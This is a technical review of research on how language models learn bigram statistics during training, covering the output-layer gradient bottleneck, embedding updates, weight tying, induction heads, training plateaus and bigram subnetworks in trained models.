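Zhao and Thrampoulidis' experiments show such an order, though on simple data. They trained a two-layer transformer of width 128 on sentences such as "The organism that hunts in groups is…", followed by a suitable animal or plant. By epoch 20 the model distinguished animals from plants. It learned finer groups, such as organisms that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found a similar order on natural text, where recurrent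 language models learned parts of speech earlier than topics.

A test on more natural text used 10,000 frequent contexts of two to six words from TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Single components mostly made no sense to a human reader, but combinations did. Words with positive values in both of the first two components were verbs. The third component then separated past from present tense, and the fifth separated the "-ing" forms. The components grouped contexts in the same way, placing those ending in "want to" or "have to" with infinitives and those ending in "was so" or "was very" with adjectives.

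All of this theory assumes a width of at least V. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggest that training a narrower model keeps the d strongest components. Their evidence is one artificial example of width 3, in which the three singular values of the logits approached the three largest in the data. But that example also used squared error, for which the d strongest components are always the best solution. With cross-entropy, as in the "Barack" example, a narrow model may find a better mixture of broad patterns and isolated pairs.

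### Does the narrow layer slow down learning?

Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output layer harms training more than it limits what the model can express. The error at each position has V numbers, one per logit, but only the gradient for h, which has d numbers, reaches the rest of the network. This gradient is the sum of the unembedding vectors, each multiplied by its token's error, so any pattern of errors for which the sum is zero has no effect on the layers below.

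In their theoretical argument, the errors over many contexts form a table whose rank is close to V, provided that most tokens are the only observed successor of at least one context. But one gradient step on the output layer and the hidden states changes the logits by a table of rank at most 2d, so it can't move all the logits in the direction that would lower the loss fastest.

This alone doesn't show how much is missing, because the remaining components might be negligible. Godey and Artzi measured how much is lost in trained GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models. The part of the error that the compression removes had 95% to 99% of the length of the whole. The removed and surviving parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the square of the whole, and the surviving part has about 14% to 31% of the original length. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the compression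 became slightly worse over the first few billion tokens and then hardly changed until a late phase of training.

A random output layer would lose about as much. On average, a random d-dimensional subspace preserves √(d/V) of a vector's length, which is 12% for the smallest GPT-2 and 25% for a model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000. This is the same factor V/d as in the "Barack" example. Moving the hidden state towards the vector of "Obama" raises the logit of "Obama" by the intended amount and changes every other logit a little at random. Those small changes make up most of the update's total length, so the update looks badly misaligned even though the model has learned the right thing about "Obama".

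To test how the output layer's rank affects training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. The models had the same transformer layers, with a width of 4,096, but their output layers ranged in rank from 32 to 4,096. The full-rank model matched the final loss of the rank-32 model after only 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the training. The average benchmark score rose from 42.0 at rank 32 to 50.4 at rank 1,024, but only to 50.8 at rank 4,096.

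*Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) accepts that the compression is real but finds no proof that it does harm. Murugan's first objection is that a low-rank output layer also restricts the logits themselves. In the terms used here, a model of rank 32 has only 32 patterns for its entire bigram table. To separate the two effects, Murugan left the logits and the update of the output layer unchanged and reduced only the rank of the signal sent back to the hidden state. The table shows how much the loss rose compared with ordinary training, averaged over five runs:

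| Rank kept | Only the signal sent back has lower rank | The output layer itself has lower rank |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 32 | +0.063 | +0.144 |
| 8 of 32 | +0.080 | +0.183 |
| 4 of 32 | +0.202 | +0.293 |
| 48 of 96 (larger model) | +0.059 | +0.180 |

Lowering the rank of the whole output layer always did more damage, so the 2-billion-parameter runs probably overstate the effect of the lost signal. But the first column is not zero, so removing directions from the signal does hurt. Whether adding directions that an ordinary model lacks would help remains open. Murugan tried several extra ways to pass back the missing part of the error, and none reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate. Godey and Artzi tried three remedies, and all of them slowed training.

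Murugan's second objection is the most relevant to bigrams. The part of the error that never reaches the hidden state still trains the output layer, because each unembedding vector's update uses its own token's uncompressed error. When the output layer starts at zero, none of the error reaches the hidden state on the first step, yet that step still encodes B. The bottleneck therefore can't prevent a model from starting to learn bigrams. At most, it slows the layers that start to train on the second step.

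When Murugan removed this part of the error from the output layer's update instead, the loss rose by 0.625, far more than in any experiment above. This makes sense because, under plain gradient descent, the output layer could then only recombine the d random patterns it started with, so it could never learn patterns that fit the language's word classes.

The two papers also disagree about SpamLang, an artificial language in which every sequence is a single randomly chosen symbol repeated. Its bigram table is the hardest case for SVD because each symbol follows only itself, so all singular values are equal and there are no broad classes to exploit. Godey and Artzi trained transformers of width 576 on 41 million tokens of SpamLang. The models learned small vocabularies easily but failed at 131,072 symbols at every learning rate tested, even though each symbol occurred about 300 times.

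Murugan notes that those 300 occurrences came from only about five sequences per symbol, compared with about 600 when the vocabulary had 1,024 symbols. In a control experiment, a simple model had to learn a fixed but arbitrary successor for each symbol from 128 training positions per symbol. Its accuracy was 100% when those positions came from 128 separate sequences, but 27% when they came from two sequences of 64 repetitions each. The models with large vocabularies may therefore have failed because their data wasn't varied enough, rather than because the output layer was narrow. However, the control is not quite the same task, since a transformer could solve SpamLang by learning to copy, and it could practise copying on any symbol.

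Another of Murugan's controls is weaker. Adding up to 3,840 output tokens to a model with 256 real ones did not raise the loss, but the added tokens were never correct, so they contributed no new successors to the bigram table. The model only has to make them all unlikely, which it can do with one shared direction.

The two sides of this dispute draw on evidence from different stages of training. Murugan's larger model had 2.26 million parameters and trained on 1.23 million tokens, far fewer than Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 runs needed to reach their unigram peak. Murugan's results are therefore fairly relevant to early learning but a poor guide to long training runs. Godey and Artzi's benchmark scores start at 5 billion tokens, long after a model like Pythia has left its bigram phase, so they mostly concern later learning.

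The newest follow-up, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), keeps the bottleneck and adds a second pathway for both predictions and gradients. Because it changes both, a lower loss would not show whether the bottleneck had hurt the model by limiting its predictions or its gradients.

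## How do bigrams reach the input embeddings, and what if input and output share one matrix?

Bigrams reach the input embeddings through the output layer. Once the unembedding vectors differ, each training step moves a token's embedding towards the average unembedding vector of the tokens that follow it. If one matrix serves as both input and output, each token's vector moves towards the vectors of the tokens that come both before and after it, and the direct path cannot distinguish "of the" from "the of".

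### The mirror image of the output update

On the direct path, h is the embedding of the current token, so wherever a is the current token, e_a receives the gradient for the hidden state, Σ_b (p(b) − 1[b = t]) u_b. Averaged over the corpus, a step of gradient descent gives

change in e_a = η P(a) Σ_b (P(b|a) − p(b|a)) u_b

While the predictions are still uniform, p(b|a) is 1/V and the coefficients are the entries of B. The input and output updates then look almost the same:

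change in u_b = η Σ_a B_ab e_a

change in e_a = η Σ_b B_ab u_b

The output update for b uses b's column of B, and the input update for a uses a's row. The input update equals ηP(a) times the difference between the average unembedding vector of a's successors and the unweighted average over the vocabulary. Common tokens therefore move fastest, and tokens with the same successors move in the same direction.

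If the output layer starts at zero, every u_b in this sum is zero and the embeddings stay where they are on the first step. By the second step, each u_b contains a mixture of its predecessors' embeddings. As long as the predictions are still nearly uniform, e_a then changes by about

η² Σ_a' (BBᵀ)_aa' e_a'

The entry of BBᵀ for a and a' is large if the two tokens share successors, just as their entry in BᵀB is large if they share predecessors. In the four-token language, "cat" and "dog" both precede "ran", so their embeddings get identical updates. Their unembedding vectors become identical, but their embeddings don't, because the embeddings started as different random vectors and the updates leave that difference unchanged.

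If the unembedding vectors start as small random vectors instead of zeros, the embeddings begin to store B on the first step. Random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so each u_b can serve as a label for its token.

If a token never occurs in the training data, its input embedding gets no gradient, but its unembedding vector still gets one through the softmax at every step. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) calculates that weight decay, which multiplies the input embedding by slightly less than 1 at each step, shrinks its length to about 10⁻¹² over a million steps with common settings. If input and output share one matrix, the output gradient reaches the same vector and keeps its length near 1.

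The successors' influence also shows up in trained models. Yao and Xu trained Qwen2.5-type models on subsets of the Pile and found that tokens with more similar successors tended to have more similar embeddings. The two similarities matched most closely for the most similar pairs.

### From single tokens to longer contexts

The formula above covers only the direct path. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu work out what the rest of a network adds to an embedding's gradient, and sort these contributions by how much context they involve. The order-0 signature of a token is the distribution of the correct answer given that the token is in the input, which on the direct path is P(b|a). The order-1 signature is the joint distribution of the answer and one other context token, and each higher order includes one more token.

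Their first model adds up the embeddings of the input tokens, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the sum, and passes the result to an output layer. If a polynomial replaces the non-linear function, the gradient for e_a becomes a sum of products. The leading order-0 term contains only an unembedding vector. The leading order-1 term multiplies that vector, entry by entry, by the embedding of one other token, and each higher order adds another embedding to the product.

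If the entries start with a typical size of d^(−γ), where γ is more than 1/2, each additional embedding multiplies the size of the term by about d^(−γ). This is 1/256 at a width of 1,024 with γ = 0.8. Order 0 therefore dominates at first, and the higher orders catch up as the embeddings grow.

The toy experiments fit this. When a network learned to add two numbers between 1 and 40, its embeddings first formed a smooth curve in numerical order, because neighbouring numbers have similar distributions of sums. Later the odd numbers separated from the even ones, a pattern that appears in the order-1 signature.

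This argument doesn't apply directly to a transformer, because its normalisation steps would rescale small embeddings before they reach the non-linear function. But we can expect a transformer to start with order 0 for another reason. Until the attention layers add much to the residual stream, the input to an MLP layer contains little besides the current token's embedding.

Yao, Hang and Xu then trained a transformer with 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, including code and mathematics. For the 200 most frequent eligible tokens, they computed the cosine between each pair of embeddings and between the corresponding next-token distributions, then correlated the two sets of cosines. The correlation rose quickly from almost zero to a peak early in training, then declined to a stable level above zero. So the embeddings learned bigram structure early and kept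 part of it.

The evidence that higher orders replaced the rest is weaker. It comes from a probe that predicts the similarities between embeddings from order-1 signatures. The probe's error on unseen tokens soon became low and stayed low. But summing an order-1 signature over the context tokens roughly recovers the next-token distribution, so a probe could do fairly well without using the context. The paper also doesn't state how small this model's initial weights were, or whether the model shared one matrix between input and output.

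The next-token distributions contain much of what people call meaning. In the same corpus, the distributions for the seven weekdays form a ring, those for numbers follow numerical order, and those for countries, colours and programming languages form separate groups. An embedding that copied only its row of the bigram table would have the same structure.

In some tasks, order 0 contains nothing useful. In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by M. If the inputs run from 1 to 20 and M divides 20, every input number has the same distribution of answers, so the early updates pull all the embeddings in the same direction. The network took thousands of epochs to reach 95% training accuracy for M = 4, 5, 10 and 20, but typically a few hundred for the other values of M.

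Yao, Hang and Xu conclude that a small initialisation can delay learning in such tasks. Comparing values of M doesn't show this by itself, because it varies the task and not the initialisation. Better evidence is that models with fixed random embeddings initially learned modular addition faster than models with trainable ones, presumably because the fixed embeddings kept the numbers distinct. Ordinary text is more favourable, because most tokens differ in what follows them.

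### Why a shared matrix makes the direct path symmetric

Weight tying uses one vector v_a as both the embedding and the unembedding of token a. This saves V × d parameters, which matters most in small models. With tying, the smallest Pythia would shrink from 70 to 45 million parameters, while the 2.8-billion-parameter version would lose less than 5%. Among open models from 2024 and 2025, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, OLMo 2 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as untied.

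On the direct path of a tied model, the logit of b after a is v_b · v_a. A dot product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so a after b gets the same logit. (The final normalisation changes this only by rescaling all the logits after a given token together, and the argument below leaves it out.) The probabilities can still differ, because the softmax divides by a different total Z for each current token. But they have to satisfy

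Z_a p(b|a) = Z_b p(a|b)

If the predictions match a real bigram table, this forces P(a)P(b|a) to equal P(b)P(a|b), so every pair must be as common in one order as in the other. But in English, "of the" is one of the most common pairs and "the of" hardly ever occurs. Neither an output bias nor the common component m helps, because both only add a number that depends on b.

Symmetric logits fit best when they give each pair the average of its frequencies in the two orders. In the four-token language, no pair occurs in both orders, so every correct successor gets half its true probability. The lowest possible loss rises by log 2, from 0.231 to 0.924 nats.

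Sharing one matrix also causes a problem with repetition. For any two tokens, the logit for repeating the token must be at least as high as the logit for switching to the other, after at least one of them. The logit of a after itself is the squared length of v_a. If "the" had a higher logit than "of" after "of", and "of" had a higher logit than "the" after "the", then the squared length of v_of − v_the would be negative, which is impossible.

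This also affects an untrained model. With the GPT convention for initial weights, a width of 768 and layers that add nothing, the current token's logit is about 15 and the others are close to zero, so the model would predict a repetition with a probability of about 0.99. Layers with random weights normally dilute this effect by adding a large component unrelated to v_a to the stream.

A single linear map is enough to break the symmetry. If a layer adds Mv_a to the stream, the logit of b becomes v_b · v_a + v_b · Mv_a, and the second term can change when a and b are swapped unless M is symmetric. The first MLP layer can do this and more. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) describes how attention breaks the symmetry in a similar way. A symmetric table of co-occurrences can't distinguish "the river flooded the bank" from its reverse, but attention can, because it multiplies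 the two tokens' vectors by different learned matrices before comparing them. How trained tied models split this work among their layers is an open question.

Tying also merges the two updates. If the predictions start out near uniform, the shared vector changes on the direct path by

change in v_a = η Σ_c (B_ac + B_ca) v_c

so it moves towards the vectors of a's usual neighbours on both sides. Yao and Xu compared this idea with Qwen2.5-3B, which is tied. They added each token's next-token and previous-token distributions, computed from their subsets of the Pile, and the similarities between these sums showed much the same blocks of related tokens as the model's vectors did. The digits from 0 to 9 were in numerical order in both. They caution that the estimate may not work for other models, because it depends on the initial weights and the true training data.

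### The output role dominates

The symmetric formula gives both roles equal weight, but trained models don't. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared the matrices of tied models with the separate input and output matrices of similar untied models. Two networks use unrelated coordinates, so they first fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other and then averaged the cosine between each token's two vectors. They also measured how many of a token's ten nearest neighbours the two matrices share:

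| Tied model | Untied model | Cosine with untied output / input matrix | Neighbours shared with output / input matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B (February 2024) | OLMo-1B (July 2024) | 0.72 / 0.53 | 73% / 50% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Pythia 2.8B | 0.64 / 0.51 | 41% / 37% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | not computed (different widths) | 71% / 37% |

The tied matrix is closer to the output matrix than to the input matrix in every comparison. The GPT-Neo comparison is the least convincing, because Pythia's input and output matrices share 61% of their neighbours, more than either shares with GPT-Neo. Differences between the two model families may therefore affect that result more than tying does. *Representational Capacity* (2026) also suggests that tied matrices are more like output matrices, since nearly all the models it found with embeddings unusually far from mutually orthogonal were tied.

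To find the cause, Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded the gradient reaching the shared matrix through its input and output roles. Over the first 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, about 70% of the total gradient norm came through the output role.

The direct path alone doesn't explain why the output gradient is larger. Both updates combine the entries of B with token vectors, so they have the same expected overall size when those vectors are random and equal in length. The common component m probably contributes, because it adds a large frequency term to the output gradient. The input gradient has no matching term, because each row of B sums to zero, so anything that all the unembedding vectors share cancels out. But the frequency term fades once the model has learned the frequencies, and the output gradient stayed larger throughout the 1,000 steps, so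 there must be other causes.

In untied models, the output matrix also moves first. By step 20,000, the average cosine between an OLMo-1B token's current and initial vectors was 0.56 in the output matrix and 0.87 in the input matrix. Part of this difference comes from averaging over the whole vocabulary, since most tokens are rare. A rare token's unembedding vector moves at every step, but its embedding gets a gradient only from texts that contain the token.

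He and colleagues trained three versions of a 31-million-parameter model that differed only in the learning rate of the output layer. With a higher rate, the output vectors became organised earlier, but the final loss changed little.

### Scaling up the input gradients

If stronger output gradients cause the bias, strengthening the input gradients should reduce it. Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input gradients by five in a tied OLMo-1B and trained it for 10,000 steps. The tied matrix's similarity to the untied input matrix rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369.

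Both changes go in the predicted direction, but they are very small, and each setting had only one run. If the output role supplies 70% of the gradient norm, multiplying the input part by five should raise the input role's share to about 68%. Yet the shared matrix still resembled the output matrix far more than the input matrix. So either gradient size is only part of the explanation, or the measurement can't detect much of the change.

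The measurement is suspect because the untied input matrix is still close to its random starting values at this stage, and another matrix can resemble those only by chance. For matrices of this size (about 50,000 tokens and a width of 2,048), fitting the best rotation between two unrelated random matrices gives an average cosine of about 0.17. At step 1,000, the measured similarity between the tied matrix and the untied input matrix was 0.172, which is no better than chance.

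The scaled model was not clearly better or worse at anything. Its perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles rose slightly, from 35.7 to 36.6. Its scores rose on some other benchmarks and fell on others.

### Does tying make models worse?

Lopardo and colleagues argue that tying harms the early layers because they have to work with vectors suited to prediction. They fitted a linear translator to each layer's hidden states so that the output layer could decode them, then measured the KL divergence from the model's final predictions. Before the first layer, the divergence was 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The stream there contains only the current token, so the test measures how good a bigram-like prediction a linear map can get from the embedding.

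The gap was larger in the other two comparisons, at 17 versus 7 bits for GPT-Neo and Pythia, and 25 versus 12 bits for the two Qwen3 models. But if the divergence is computed in the usual direction, uniform guessing over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens can't score worse than 15.6 bits. The 17-bit result is worse than that, so the translators were probably far from their best possible fit, and the gap may partly reflect how hard they are to train. Lopardo and colleagues also acknowledge that later layers may make up for the difference.

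Direct comparisons of tied and untied models give mixed results. In a 2020 experiment, untying a multilingual BERT-style model raised its average benchmark score from 62.3 to 62.7. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *onóna* that giving a tied 142-million-parameter model a separate output matrix raised its loss by 0.006 nats, despite adding 39 million parameters. That difference is tiny and comes from one seed, but untying removes the symmetry restriction completely, so one would expect a clear gain if the restriction hurt performance. Even a small model's layers can apparently compensate for it.

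Luo and colleagues keep the tying but use two shared tables. The input is the average of a token's two vectors, and the output mixes the predictions from both tables. This lowered the loss in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.0285 nats in the plain 142-million-parameter model. They attribute the gain to the wider range of distributions a mixture can express. But using two tables also removes the symmetry of the direct path. The logits now include products of a vector from one table with a vector from the other, and these can differ between "of the" and "the of". Nobody has tested whether this accounts for any of the improvement.

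## What becomes of the bigram component as training goes on?

The bigram table mostly stays in the network, but the model's predictions no longer match it. Once a model matches the table, it can lower its loss further only by using earlier context, so it starts to make different predictions for contexts that end in the same token. Researchers can still recover the table from a small share of a trained model's weights, although part of this result also holds for untrained layers.

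### Why the gradient turns to earlier context

Suppose a model gives " mat" a probability of 0.01 after every " the", which is how often " mat" follows " the" in the corpus. In a fifth of these positions, earlier words such as "sat on" raise the true probability to 0.05, and in the rest it is zero. The model's prediction is then 0.04 too low in a fifth of the positions and 0.01 too high in the rest, so its errors average to zero.

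If a weight affects all these positions in the same way, the gradients from the two groups cancel. This happens to every weight on the direct path, because that path depends only on the current token. A weight whose effect differs between the two groups, such as one that lets an attention layer pass on "sat", still gets a gradient. The remaining gradient therefore trains the parts of the network that use earlier context.

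Once the model has learned to tell the two groups apart, it predicts 0.05 in one and zero in the other, but its average prediction over all the positions after " the" is still 0.01. Even a perfect language model therefore reproduces the bigram table on average, so minimizing the loss never requires the model to unlearn the table, only to add corrections for the context.

### Corpus-wide bigrams before induction heads

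Bietti and colleagues used artificial text to study how this transition happens. They sampled characters from a bigram table of Shakespeare's text, which has 65 characters, but changed the rows for a few "trigger" characters in each sequence. Within a sequence, the same randomly chosen character always followed a given trigger, but that character changed from one sequence to the next. The corpus-wide table predicts most of this text well, but to predict what follows a trigger, a model has to use what followed it earlier in the same sequence.

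Transformers do this with an induction head, a pair of attention heads in two successive layers. The first head copies into each position the token that came just before it. The second head attends to a position where this copy matches the current token, and predicts the token at that position. If "Barack Obama" occurred earlier and the current token is "Barack", the second head attends to "Obama", which carries a copy of "Barack", and predicts "Obama" again. After a trigger's first appearance, a two-layer transformer predicted the following character with more than 99% accuracy if all sequences used the same triggers, and 95% if the triggers varied too. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

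They followed the order of learning in a simpler model whose embedding and unembedding vectors stayed at their random starting values. The model therefore had to store the bigram table in a feedforward layer, which was just a matrix. This matrix came close to the table early in training, while the induction head took longer to learn.

The attention layers learned from the output backwards. The second layer first learned which token to predict for each token it attends to, then where to attend. Finally, the first layer learned to attend to the previous token. Training the attention weights achieved nothing while the second layer's output matrix was frozen. Im and colleagues used a chain-rule argument to derive a similar order for value matrices and attention weights, and that argument explains these results too.

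After the induction head had formed, the feedforward matrix moved slightly away from the bigram table again. Bietti and colleagues suggest that this was because its input now included the induction head's output, which could help in choosing between the two sources of predictions. If so, the matrix was gaining a second function while still storing bigram statistics.

### Bigrams inferred within one context

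The word "bigram" has a different meaning in some later papers on this subject. In the experiments of Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, every sequence came from its own random bigram table, usually with only two or three tokens. Averaged over all the sequences, each token is equally likely to follow any other, so the corpus-wide table is useless. The model has to count pairs in the sequence it is reading. If a has occurred N times so far (not counting the current position) and b followed it c times, the best estimate of P(b|a) is

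(c + 1) / (N + k)

where k is the number of different tokens.

Two-layer transformers began with uniform predictions, then quickly moved to predictions based on the token frequencies of the current sequence. They stayed near these for a long time before switching rapidly to predictions based on the sequence's pair counts. The order resembles that of ordinary training, but the mechanism is different. A model can learn corpus-wide bigrams without attention, but to use pair counts it needs an induction head that averages over all earlier matches. In Bietti and colleagues' data, which contained both kinds of bigram, models learned the corpus-wide ones first.

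Edelman and colleagues also found evidence that the frequency stage delays learning. When they trained on tables chosen so that token frequencies carried no information, the models found the pair-count solution much sooner, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. Their analysis of a simplified model gives a possible reason. At first, the gradient mostly pushes the first layer to attend to the current token, which gives frequency counts. It starts pushing the layer towards the previous token only after the second layer has moved towards its correct weights.

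This doesn't show that corpus-wide frequencies delay corpus-wide bigrams, which involve no such dependence between attention layers.

### Why training can stall at a shorter context

Long plateaus like the one in Edelman and colleagues' runs are a little puzzling, since the model could lower its loss a lot by using more context. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains them by showing that the gradient is nearly zero there.

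Varre and colleagues used a more general version of the task, in which each sequence comes from its own random n-gram table. A model can solve this with an n-gram estimator, which finds earlier places in the sequence where the same last n − 1 tokens appeared and counts what came next. A k-gram estimator with k smaller than n matches only the last k − 1 tokens, so its predictions are worse. They prove that the weights for a k-gram estimator are a near-stationary point, meaning that the gradient there is almost zero even though the loss could still fall.

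The proof starts from the cancellation in the " mat" example. The gradient for any weight θ is the average, over all contexts, of

Σ_b (p(b) − P(b|context)) × ∂ log p(b)/∂θ

where the last factor is how fast the log-probability of b changes with the weight. If this factor depends only on the table behind the sequence and the last k − 1 tokens, one can average the true probabilities over everything that came earlier. The sum is then zero when the model's predictions are right *given those k − 1 tokens*.

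This can hold for every weight, even those that could bring in more context. In their transformer, one first-layer head copies the token one step back, another copies the token two steps back, and so on. The second layer compares these copies. Switching off the second head and the second-layer weights that read its output turns a trigram estimator into a bigram estimator. Neither part then gets a gradient, because a small change to one has no effect on the model's output while the other is off.

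The product xy behaves the same way at x = y = 0. Its slope in x is y and its slope in y is x, so both slopes are zero, although changing x and y together would change the product. Ordinary training avoids this problem on its first step, even if the output layer starts at zero, because the embeddings that layer multiplies are not zero.

In practice, training only passes near such a point, so the two factors are small but not zero. They grow very slowly at first and then faster and faster, which produces a plateau in the loss curve followed by a sudden drop.

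Varre and colleagues saw this in a small experiment with a vocabulary of five tokens, trigram tables and sequences of 32 tokens. Both first-layer heads began by attending equally to all earlier tokens. Both then settled on the previous token, and the loss stayed flat until one head moved to the token two steps back. During the plateau, the second head duplicated the first rather than being switched off. They show that such duplicate configurations are also near-stationary. With 4-gram tables, the loss plateaued at the levels of the shorter n-gram estimators.

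The theorem strictly holds only for very long sequences and very large attention weights. It locates the flat regions but does not establish whether training will come near one or how long it will stay there.

For ordinary language models, I would expect the stall at the bigram table to be much weaker than in these experiments.

Language models' attention layers start with random weights, so they pass on some information about the context from the beginning of training. The bigram error also fades later when the previous token is rare, so by the time the model has learned what follows "Barack", it may already be using longer contexts after " the".

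### Recovering the table from a trained model

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen tested whether some subset of a trained model's weights can predict bigrams without the rest. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about 1 billion parameters. Their method sets the weights outside the subset to zero and leaves those inside it unchanged.

Since nobody could try every subset, they made the choice gradual. Each weight gets a multiplier between 0 and 1, which starts at one half. Gradient descent then adjusts the multipliers while the weights themselves stay frozen. The loss has two parts:

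cross-entropy with the bigram table + λ × average multiplier

The first part of the objective rewards predictions that match P(b|a), and the second penalizes keeping weights. During the search, a function that grows steeper pushes each weight's multiplier towards 0 or 1, until almost every weight is clearly either removed or kept. The search takes 5,000 to 10,000 steps.

Across eight models, the surprisals of the best subnetworks correlated with those of the bigram table at 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the full models. The correlation stopped improving once subnetworks had roughly 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork of only 1.4 million weights, or 0.17% of those in the layers, reached 0.959.

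These counts leave out the normalisation parameters and the embedding and unembedding matrices, which the method never masks. In Pythia 1B, the two matrices hold about 200 million parameters, so the whole bigram predictor is far larger than 10 million parameters, and it does grow with the model. The 10 million figure is also less informative for Pythia 70M, the smallest model, which has only about 19 million weights in its layers. Ten million is about half of them, which is roughly what the search keeps when λ is zero.

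### What the first layer does

The first MLP layer contains more of the subnetwork's weights than any other part of the model. It is the first place after the embedding where a non-linear function can turn "the current token is a" into "these tokens tend to follow a".

Chang and Bergen checked this by measuring how far each layer's vectors are from the input embeddings and from the final hidden states. For each comparison, they fitted a linear map from one set of vectors to the other and calculated the typical angle by which the map rotates them. In GPT-2 large, the angle to the input embeddings rose from 0 to 56 degrees in the first layer, while the angle to the final hidden states fell from 71 to 46 degrees. The bigram subnetworks showed a similar jump, while random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model showed a much smaller one.

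By the end of Pythia 1B's training, about 18% of the subnetwork's weights were in attention layers. Most of these were in the matrices that determine what attention adds to the residual stream, but about a third were in those that determine where it attends. A bigram prediction doesn't use earlier positions, so it is not obvious what that third contributes.

### Still learning bigrams after the bigram phase

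The subnetworks also show that bigram learning continues after the full model's predictions start to move away from the table. In Pythia 1B, the subnetworks matched the table best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did.

The argument about averages makes this unsurprising. Whenever the model's average prediction after a token differs from the bigram table, the gradient still pushes that average toward the table, which takes a long time for rarer tokens. Meanwhile, the model already uses context after common tokens, and this lowers the full model's correlation with the table.

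After step 4,000, the table became slightly harder to extract. With 500,000 weights, the estimated correlation fell from 0.949 at that step to 0.919 at step 143,000, the end of training. This decline is small for a period that covers 97% of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model partly reuses the same weights for more precise predictions. Changes in the embeddings could also explain the decline, since every subnetwork depends on them and they keep changing too.

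### Subnetworks in untrained models

A search over millions of weights is powerful enough to find things that training did not put there. Chang and Bergen tested for this by running the same search on models with random weights, this time with λ at zero:

| Correlation with the bigram table | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trained model | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.680 |
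| Subnetwork of the trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Subnetwork of a fully random model | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Subnetwork of random layers, with trained embeddings and unembeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Trained embeddings and unembeddings, joined by a fitted linear map | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |

The fourth row weakens the claim that the trained layers store the bigram table, because random layers do almost as well. The search can apparently find the necessary transformation in random weights, as long as the vectors at both ends already encode which tokens follow which.

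The fully random models did worse, but 0.896 is still high. Some of this probably reflects word frequencies, which also correlate with the bigram table.

Chang and Bergen reply that the correlations are lower in fully random models, that the subnetworks reproduce the jump in the first layer, and that removing the subnetworks badly damages trained models. The first point is true but doesn't address models with random layers and trained embeddings. The second is also fairly weak, because any network that makes good bigram predictions from current tokens has to change its vectors from representing the current token to representing the prediction somewhere.

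The concentration in the first MLP layer was also already there at step 0, so it cannot be evidence that training stores bigrams in that layer. Chang and Bergen think it may come from the architecture combined with the loss, perhaps because earlier layers get larger gradients.

Comparing very small subnetworks would be more informative, because with λ at zero the search keeps about half of all the weights and so has a lot of freedom. If random layers with trained embeddings could not match the table with only 0.17% of their weights, that would show training had made the layers' part of the table more compact.

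### Removing the subnetwork

The removal experiment is the strongest of the three replies because it tests the trained layers directly. Deleting the bigram subnetwork from the full model raised the loss enormously, and the model only repeated one frequent token. Deleting the same number of random weights from each part of the model made almost no difference.

Chang and Bergen also searched for the subnetwork that best imitates the full model. When they allowed it very few weights, its predictions were closer to the bigram table than to the full model's predictions. In Pythia 1B, it contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork's weights, 15 times as many as expected by chance. Although it was somewhat larger than the bigram subnetwork, removing it did about as much damage.

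The weights the search finds clearly matter to the model, but it is less clear that they matter because they predict bigrams. The search presumably favours weights with a large effect on the output, and the random control did not match the subnetwork in that respect. Every later layer also relies on what the first MLP layer adds to the residual stream, so damage there could disrupt much more than bigram predictions.

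The available tests can't show whether a full model forms a bigram prediction in its early layers and then corrects it, and Chang and Bergen do not claim that it does. Applying the output layer directly to early hidden states misses predictions stored in a different form. Fitting a linear map first can produce bigram predictions even from the embeddings alone, as the last row of the table shows.

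### Giving the model an n-gram table

If a network uses weights and layers to reconstruct what usually follows a few tokens, a lookup table could supply that information instead. Several models from 2026 include such tables. Their shortest keys combine the previous and current tokens, so they work like a trigram table for predicting the next token. They don't store the bigram probability P(b|a), which a model can already look up through the current token's embedding.

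A simple version came from the modded-nanogpt speedrun, where ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, added a table with about 250,000 rows, five times the vocabulary size. A hash function assigns each pair of tokens to a fixed but effectively random row. Before every layer, the model multiplies that row by a number it learns for that layer and adds the result to the residual stream. All the rows start at zero.

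Many pairs have to share each row. The 130 million different pairs in Barkeshli and colleagues' sample average about 500 per row. But most pairs are extremely rare, so a common pair seldom shares its row with another common one.

The new version reached the target loss in 1,600 steps instead of 1,765. Total time fell from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds, and ClassicLarry attributes 5.1 of the 5.6 seconds saved to the table and the rest to an unrelated fix. Time fell proportionally less than the number of steps because the large table makes each step slower. Nobody in the discussion could explain why three of the learned multipliers became negative, which makes those layers subtract the table's vector.

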